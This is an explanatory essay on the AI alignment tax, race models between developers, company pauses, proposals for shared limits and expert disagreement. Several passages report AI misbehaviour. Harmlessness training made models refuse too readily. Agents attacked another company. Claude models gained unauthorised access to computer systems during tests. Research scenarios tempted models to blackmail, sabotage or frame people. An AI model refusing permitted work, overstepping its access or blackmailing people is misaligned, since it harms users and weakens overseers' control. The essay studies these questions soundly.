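### Can the tax be negative?

Some alignment techniques make a model more capable or easier to sell, and preference training is the clearest example. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so this was a large commercial advantage. All the leading developers now use preference training, and they would have had good reason to even if they cared nothing about safety.

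Anthropic researchers reached a similar conclusion by testing models' capabilities. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of many sizes to be helpful and harmless. The small models got worse at a range of language tasks. The two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, got better at tasks when they weren't shown examples first, and did about as well as before when they were. The same training also made large coding models better at programming. Bai and colleagues called these gains "alignment bonuses". However, they had collected the human feedback using their 52-billion-parameter models, which may have made it more suitable for large models.

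Prompting, an even simpler technique, showed the same pattern. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), a prompt designed to make models helpful, honest and harmless reduced the capabilities of small models but only slightly affected those of large models, sometimes improving them.

Investments that improve alignment and raise profits within about a year are sometimes called alignment windfalls. Interpretability tools could be one, because engineers can also use them to find ordinary faults. So could an AI research assistant that breaks its work into steps the user can check, since its customers pay for accuracy. A company can only exploit the windfalls it knows about, and it has a reason to keep any it finds secret. Outside researchers could therefore change what companies do by finding and publishing more of them.

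The main objection is that "alignment training" combines two kinds of training. Training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful almost by definition. Training it to refuse harmful requests might still make it less useful, and the benefits of the first kind could hide this. Bai and colleagues compared their trained models with raw pretrained models, so their main result reflects both effects together.

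Their other experiments suggest that helpfulness and harmlessness do conflict. They trained preference models, which score answers, on examples of only one of these qualities. Each model did much worse than chance at judging the other quality. When they trained an assistant for both, it learned to refuse too readily, because a reply such as "I can't answer that" easily earned a high harmlessness score. They partly corrected this by training on more helpfulness prompts.

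Larger models were again less affected. Making harmlessness ten times as important in training reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a tiny model but only 1.5% in the largest.

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that training for helpfulness and harmlessness at once still creates tension between them. Reward models trained only on harmlessness did worse on ordinary tests of helpfulness. Unexpectedly, they did better on tests with answers that looked helpful but were misleading or imprecise. Harmlessness can also have commercial value. Few companies would want to sell the early version of GPT-4 that was trained only to be helpful, which suggested targeted assassination to a tester who had asked how to slow down AI progress.

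The evidence for a negative alignment tax is therefore strong for preference training as a whole, at least in large models, but much weaker for harmlessness training alone. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on evaluation and safety, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

The profit motive also won't reliably lead companies to solve every alignment problem. Customers notice when a model ignores instructions, but they may never notice that it would misbehave in rare circumstances. Even if alignment work pays for itself, a company might earn more by spending the same money on capability.

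### When does a company accept the cost?

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the safety organisation Redwood Research, has proposed a simple model in which a company uses a sufficiently reliable alignment technique if the pressure to use it is greater than the inconvenience. The pressure can come from the company's own leaders and employees, among others. Shlegeris compares it to the pressure that gets companies to spend money on animal welfare or the environment.

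A technique can be inconvenient in ways that researchers don't usually count when they measure the alignment tax. Suppose that safe training required code in Haskell, a programming language in which it is harder to make certain mistakes. The resulting models might be just as good, but almost all machine-learning tools are written for Python, so the company would have to do a lot of tedious work to switch. A technique might also be complicated, or need skills the company lacks. Shlegeris suspects that machine-learning researchers underuse human raters partly because they find raters annoying to work with.

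In this model, a company might not use a good technique because it hardly cares, because it cares but finds the technique too inconvenient, or because the technique might make its products uncompetitive. Shlegeris would be surprised by the first, because he thinks people could persuade basically all the existing companies to do fairly easy things. More applied research could prevent the second. In the third case, even a lot of pressure might not be enough to get the company to use the technique.

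Anthropic's new classifiers are cheap to use. They work alongside an existing model, add about 1% to computing costs and rarely bother customers, so even modest pressure should be enough to get them adopted. The first version was less robust against attacks, but Anthropic's researchers said its costs limited its use. Under Shlegeris's model, lower costs make wider use more likely even if Anthropic cares no more about safety than before.

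Developers may still fail to adopt a technique that takes little work. Redwood estimates that a couple of weeks' work on a reliable check would have stopped Anthropic from accidentally scoring chains of thought. The lapse looks more like a lack of attention than a decision that the check was too much work. It also shows a weakness of the model, which is that nobody has measured pressure and inconvenience on a common scale, so people can explain almost any decision afterwards by saying that one was greater than the other. The model is more useful for comparing techniques within one company, where the pressure is roughly the same.

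Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that predict but don't act, would need a different training method. Frontier developers now train their models to use tools and complete long tasks, and sell them as agents. A company that switched would have to replace much of its training, testing and product design. Designs that come with a mathematical safety proof could require even bigger changes.

Better engineering could remove some of that inconvenience, but perhaps not the large loss of capability that Dung and Mai expect. If they are right, Scientist AI falls under Shlegeris's third explanation. If only one company adopted it, that company would probably lose customers to rivals that still sold agents, even if its leaders and employees wanted the safer design.

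## What does competition do to the choice?

Competitive pressure on frontier developers comes from investors who expect a return, as well as from rivals who could take their customers. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in spending on AI over five years. Frontier developers will have to earn a profit on that investment while keeping customers from switching to cheaper models that anyone can download.

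### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race that only one team can win. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI system. That system is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

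Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a safe system, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how much the team minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. Once the leader has chosen a safety level *s*, the rival can do one of two things:

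- It can accept defeat. The leader's system is safe with probability *s*, so the rival expects *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is enough to win. It then expects about *s* − Δ.

The rival does better by cutting safety if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. If the leader is any safer than that, the rival will overtake it. The most safety the leader can afford is therefore

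*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*),

which matches the result that Armstrong and colleagues give. For a lead of 0.2, it works out as follows.

| How much the rival minds losing (*e*) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, the rival would have to drop to a safety level of 0.2 to win. Its expected payoff would be 0.2 if it did and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it didn't, so it has no reason to cut safety. The calculation uses only the rival's enmity, so even a leader that cares a great deal about safety has to take risks if a close rival hates losing.

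### More teams and more information

To find the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and *µ*. When *µ* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. They then compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, not even its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows the capability of all teams.

With *n* teams that know nothing, all of them choose the same safety level. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains *sed*/*µ* on average. It would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut makes its system less safe, so it loses *d*/*n* on average. Teams choose the safety level where the gain equals the loss, which is *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if *µ*/(*en*) is above 1.

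The other two situations require integrals over the possible capabilities. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for *µ* = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

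The race is more dangerous when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities, because they can better judge when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak can make up for it by cutting safety, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to do the same. Frontier developers can test each other's released models, so the right-hand column probably fits their situation best, although they know less about each other's unreleased models.

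Adding teams usually raises the risk too. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

### When better safety methods help

In the model, a technique that sacrifices less capability makes the race safer. If better engineering halves the capability a team loses per unit of safety, the rival has to give up twice as much safety to catch up, so the leader can maintain twice as much. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety level rises from 0.2 to 0.4. This is another reason to reduce the alignment tax.

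A better method can also lead developers to take more risk, an effect known as risk compensation. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, the leader's system is safe with probability 0.4. Suppose both teams then get a free safeguard that prevents 10% of the disasters that would otherwise happen. If the leader keeps its precautions at 0.4, its system is safe with probability 0.46. But the rival now expects 0.28 from overtaking and only 0.23 from accepting defeat, because the safeguard has made taking fewer precautions less dangerous. To stay ahead, the leader has to reduce its precautions to about 0.29. Even with the safeguard, its system is then safe with probability 0.36, down from the original 0.4.

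With these numbers, the safeguard makes the leader's system safer only if it prevents more than a quarter of disasters. A technique's success in an experiment may therefore overstate its benefit in a race, though the example doesn't prove that real safeguards backfire.

The model has one race, one winner and one possible disaster, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months and can learn from smaller accidents. It has no regulators, and no customers who prefer a safer product. It also assumes that all safety work puts a team at a disadvantage, but preference training makes AI systems more useful. Finally, it assumes that the teams know how dangerous each shortcut is, although even experts disagree about that.

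### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Two changes to safety frameworks show companies preparing for the situation the model describes. One is OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, which allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective.

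Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It made the change in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on.

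That argument is sound in the model, where a team that drops out leaves the race to someone else. It is also convenient for a company that wants to keep going. OpenAI's clause lets it loosen its rules after a rival has acted, whereas Anthropic gave up a commitment before any particular rival had forced it to. Both changes made the companies' promises less useful for predicting what they would do under pressure, though neither shows that a company went on to use weaker safeguards.

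OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). That position is hard to reconcile with the 2025 clause.

### OpenAI's pauses

In August 2026 OpenAI paused development after finding early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its framework. The framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level while it worked out further safeguards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Fortune also reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

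OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several separate measures. Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could restart. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller experiments. It also delayed many projects involving Astra until they met stricter security requirements.

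OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of that burden is permanent. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring would need about 20% as much computing as the model activity it checks, compared with about 1% for Anthropic's newest classifiers, which do a narrower job.

The simple model doesn't predict this pause, because it implies that a company with close rivals has no time to pause. But the model omits two of OpenAI's reasons: its agents had just attacked another company, and it had published a rule that outsiders could hold it to. The pause was also short, and OpenAI released Astra in September.

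Anthropic did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. It adds that both companies were slowing some work or releases, but neither was stopping.

### How much is six weeks?

Anthropic announced its own delay three months later. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, or parameters, from theft. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

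Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the gap between the leading American developers is usually a few months at most, and they seldom lead China by more than 6–12 months. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, and could be more than Anthropic's entire lead. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) predicts that the company will have less than a month of lead to use for safety.

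In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, because Anthropic continues its research in the meantime. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Six weeks and 2–3 days measure different things. Anthropic starts one large training run six weeks late, but it can use those weeks to find better methods for that run and improve the models it already has. The delay therefore probably reduces Anthropic's lead by less than Amodei's comparison suggests. It also gives society little extra time, so its main benefit would have to come from what Anthropic does in those weeks, such as making its weights harder to steal.

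Anthropic is experimenting with a less striking measure that could matter more. It will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into more capable models. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up while AI was taking over AI research, the wait would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The delays can add up because the wait applies to every new model.

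Outsiders can't easily check whether the six-week delay was a sacrifice. StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's announcement to the forum LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one commenter wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have used its computers for post-training anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

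### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) believes that competition can also make companies more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives it as a reason for founding Anthropic. If a company publishes a safety technique, its rivals can adopt it. If a responsible practice attracts good employees, rivals have to match it or lose them. Published risk analyses also help the public oversee the whole industry.

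Hiring is his most detailed example. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

Embedded evaluators provide some evidence that good practice can spread between competitors. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Altman responded almost at once, calling it "a great idea" and promising that OpenAI would do the same (Reece, *Pacing the frontier*, 2026). OpenAI had its first agreements by mid-November. Good practice can also spread from OpenAI to Anthropic. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident led Anthropic to search its own test records.

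However, these practices are a small burden compared with a delay in training. When OpenAI paused training in August, Anthropic explained why it didn't need to do the same. So far, there is much better evidence of a race to the top for practices that a company can add without falling behind.

Amodei himself describes a tension in the strategy, since staying ahead gives a company more influence on its rivals but also speeds up the field. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz builds on this point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), arguing that Anthropic is running one race towards superintelligence and another towards better safety practice, and is drawing its rivals into both. This might be worthwhile if the best safety practice were good enough, but Mowshowitz considers it "woefully inadequate". He also notes that a company can set an example from second place.

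He likes the hiring effect but sees a possible flaw in it. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known for, so other companies may get a false impression of what candidates care about.

Shaya Zarkesh, who led an infrastructure team at Anthropic before he resigned in 2026, objects that the strategy makes it easier for people inside the company to justify compromises on safety. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) accepts that Anthropic's founders and employees have good motives, but argues that if they believe Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead becomes an altruistic goal. He found that any decision that risked falling behind needed a very strong justification.

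His account fits the race model well. A team can mind losing because it is greedy or because it expects the winner to do harm, and the effect is the same. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can maintain complete safety if its rival's enmity is 0.2. If distrust of the leader raises the rival's enmity to 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.4.

Zarkesh sees the same distrust in how Anthropic treats other companies. Yang Liang's *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (2026), a Chinese news report on the letter, describes Zarkesh's worry that Anthropic's staff are too quick to see OpenAI's safety measures as competitive tactics. Zarkesh also thinks that Anthropic's progress pushes OpenAI and Google to focus on using AI to improve AI. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) quotes him as saying that it is hard to lead people by example after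 alienating them.

This is one former employee's interpretation, and Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with important alignment research and real investments in safety, including the pretraining delay. CA23, another critic of Anthropic's strategy, thinks the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. The race to the top may well work as Amodei describes but improve safety too little to offset the faster progress that comes with it.

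### Why companies ask for shared limits

If every company slows down together, none of them loses its place. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements to do this as a way out of the race, but in their model promises may not be enough. Suppose two teams agree on complete safety, with a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 0.5. The second team expects 0.5 if it keeps its word, but about 0.8 if it secretly cuts its safety level to just below 0.8, because it then wins. An agreement therefore needs a way to catch cheating, which is why Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down.

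His September essay also called for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, followed by an attempt at global coordination. The AI Daily Brief reports that more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, have asked the US government to support such an international effort.

OpenAI has proposed a way to measure what a shared limit would apply to. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model reads text it hasn't seen before, one token at a time, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens its log-perplexity is

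*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*.

Lower log-perplexity is better. A value of 0.7 means that the model's average uncertainty is about the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's models have fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68–0.7, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross a common limit until they can understand and monitor models better, for example with a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He has not proposed a level or a date for the first limit.

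OpenAI published its own figures even though they show competitors where it stands. In the race model, such openness is usually more dangerous than nobody knowing where anyone stands. But companies can't agree on a limit without some shared measure of how close they are to it.

One of perplexity's weaknesses as that measure is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which makes its perplexity per token look lower. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the sum of −ln *pᵢ* is 800 for both. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their scores per token are 0.80 and 0.64, and the second would appear to have passed Pachocki's window. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to correct for, which is true if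 everyone measures perplexity per character or on some other common scale.

A more serious problem is that the measure covers only pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they are almost three years apart. Most of the progress in between came from post-training and teaching models to reason.

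Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. He compared 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a combined capabilities index rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% confidence interval 35–75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. If closed models behave similarly, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially since a cap would push companies to work harder on post-training.

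Companies could also game the measure. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely reducing the capabilities it cares about. He would prefer to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Under a cap on finished models, companies would keep discovering better methods, and progress could jump as soon as the cap ended. Lifland also favours limits on computing power for research.

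Agreement on any of these measures still looks distant. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman told employees about three proposals the industry had discussed, and stresses how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to accept one. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic prefers to measure capabilities directly but hasn't named a specific alternative to perplexity.

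An agreement among American companies would also leave out their Chinese competitors. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than American companies' 6–12 month lead, and so would probably require an international deal. Amodei puts more weight on what democratic countries can do first. Fudan University summarises a proposal for a pause that would start only if frontier laboratories in several countries stopped together and could verify that the others had stopped.

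### What antitrust law allows

An AI company can legally slow down on its own, but agreeing with its rivals to slow down may be illegal. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally treat a plain agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering any benefits. A promise by rival developers to delay their next models could look like such an agreement.

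A safety motive may not protect AI developers from antitrust law if they agree to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competitive bidding and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that antitrust law doesn't let competitors decide that competition is unsafe.

Other kinds of cooperation carry less legal risk. Courts usually judge technical standards by weighing their benefits against any harm to competition, so developers have more freedom to publish safety research, share test methods or agree on how to report incidents. Pachocki's common measure would be easier to defend than his common limit. Companies unsure about a plan can ask the Justice Department whether it would object.

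Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Congress could require every company to follow the same limit, or exempt certain agreements from antitrust law. The law generally allows competitors to ask Congress together for either measure, even if it would reduce competition between them. Some critics suspect that reducing competition is the aim. POP RDI; RET;'s *dario, please!* (2026), a hostile blog post, accuses Amodei of using fear of AI to obtain an antitrust waiver and restrict downloadable models. A limit set and enforced by an independent agency would be less open to that objection than one the leading companies write for themselves.

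## How does disagreement among experts affect what is used?

Even a developer that wants to be careful has to decide how much care is enough, and experts give very different answers. They disagree about how hard alignment is, whether today's techniques will work on more capable models, and how long it would take to find better ones.

Some experts summarise their view as a "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe such as human extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) quotes figures of 0% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, and almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. These figures are guesses from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. They show that opinions vary widely, but not what a typical researcher thinks.

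### How hard is alignment?

Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, has drawn a scale of how hard alignment might be, running from trivial to impossible. In between, it is as hard as inventing the steam engine, then the Apollo programme, then solving P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science.

Amodei thinks the odds of an AI disaster depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds. He also expects carefully built AI systems to help defend against careless ones, and believes developers and governments can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. He opposes a halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed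 it could build AI safely.

The AI Futures Project thinks the right choices would take much longer. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI systems speed up the research. Amodei suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future models. Lifland welcomes the idea, but his group estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. Better alignment research alone wouldn't settle the argument, because the two sides also disagree about politics.

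Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are even more pessimistic. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, so nobody chooses the goals a system ends up with. Many different goals can produce good behaviour during training. The differences may only become visible once a system is powerful enough to act on them, and by then people would not get a second try. They conclude that no current method is good enough and that governments should ban the development of superintelligence.

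Amodei has objected that arguments like this assume an AI that pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text. Yudkowsky replied that the number of goals makes no difference, because a superintelligence that had a hundred goals would still use up nearly everything to achieve them. Evidence from today's models can't easily settle this, because Yudkowsky's claim is about far more capable systems.

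Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and posts as evhub (2025), wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", but that he was still very worried about later ones. One reason for worry, given in *Returning to ARC*, is that monitoring and similar safeguards will probably stop working when people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even if someone points it out to them. Nobody knows when that will happen, and many methods could fail at about the same time.

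Other researchers think people overstate the danger. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", expect it to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, giving institutions time to adapt. They also argue that safety depends heavily on how people use a model, so defences such as better computer security matter more than perfecting the model. Some sceptics go further and claim that AI systems are tools without goals of their own. That is harder to defend now that METR has documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. But an agent can do this while pursuing its assigned task, so these cases don't show that AI systems want power for its own sake.

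### What surveys find

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Roughly 40% put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power above 10%.

A newer survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), appears to show much less concern. It is based on 4,260 responses from 99,516 invited researchers who had published AI papers. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% of respondents gave answers about existential risk and 4% about alignment and control. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%) were more common answers. Only 9% thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits.

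The two results are compatible, because someone can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry most about fraud or propaganda. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as forecasters, which they think hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. Their own question is weak in another way, because it shows what people rank first but not how likely they think anything is. They also collected answers in June and July 2024, before OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length.

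Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. He surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, about 10% of those he contacted. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. So at least 20% agreed with both, which is consistent if they think the risks are real but smaller than people say.

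The answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool, and people in the other saw it as an agent that might become uncontrollable. The table shows average agreement with some of the statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
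| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

AGI here means AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Safety researchers were much more likely than the others to think that existing methods could produce AGI, so part of the disagreement about safety may be about how capable AI will become.

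Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the research. 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23 (about 5% of the variation in answers), and the causation could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field also had respondents read a short passage, in most cases about the dangers of advanced technology, and it didn't significantly change their views. The safety researchers are also a weak comparison group, because there were only about ten of them and most came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey.

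Who takes part in a poll can greatly change the result. In February 2026, organisers of a meeting on existential risk polled attendees before it began. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median chance of 25% that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, so even people who work on the problem disagree widely.

### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

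Researchers at Anthropic have published two assessments of alignment training that seem to conflict. In the more encouraging one, from May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues used fictional dilemmas that put a model in charge of a task and gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They tested older Claude models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published its work on such scenarios, so the models could not have read about the test.

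The most efficient training data were the conversations in which the model advises users on their own dilemmas, even though they looked nothing like the test. About 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples in which an AI resists temptation. The quality of the advice also mattered, as the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrites each answer to fit its constitution.

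Other experiments added descriptions of tools to ordinary training against harmful requests. The models never needed the tools, but they improved faster on the dilemmas. The benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He said Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

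Strictly speaking, the two don't conflict. Kutasov and colleagues show that some training can carry over to very different situations, while Lindsey describes how training often fails to do so. The earlier work also contains examples of this failure. Training on close copies of the test did little for the models' behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the dilemmas when the AI had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed than when asked what they themselves believed.

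An experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, may help explain why results vary so much. They trained models on documents about a behaviour specification before the usual alignment training. Two models given the same alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents described. A developer therefore can't predict what a model will learn from a set of examples without considering what it learned earlier.

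Results outside the laboratory have been mixed. Anthropic has applied the techniques from the May work to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Yet Claude models later gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic blamed weak operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both problems in earlier system cards. The techniques were not enough to prevent this behaviour, although the models might have behaved worse without them.

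People can use the same results to support different conclusions. An optimist can point out that Anthropic found a serious fault, identified a likely cause and greatly reduced the fault with a small amount of data. A pessimist can reply that the researchers needed repeated tests to find what worked, were surprised by the answer and still don't fully understand it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that developers won't be able to safely repeat tests like this on a superintelligence. Training may also have partly taught the models to recognise the scenario as a test, in which case the improvement would be smaller than it looks.

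In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. Its best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. They also worked on tests it had not optimised for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This supports the hope that AI can speed up safety research. But Chen and colleagues chose problems that public benchmarks can already measure, while Lifland's doubts are mainly about problems that nobody yet knows how to measure. Anthropic acknowledges in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging".

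### Choosing which experts to follow

Experts don't agree on a test of alignment, so they can judge the same technique by different standards. Someone who shares Amodei's view can ask whether it makes the next model safer, while someone who shares Yudkowsky's can ask whether it would work the first time on a superintelligence, which no experiment on today's models can show. If experts agreed on a test, a company that ignored the best technique would have to explain why.

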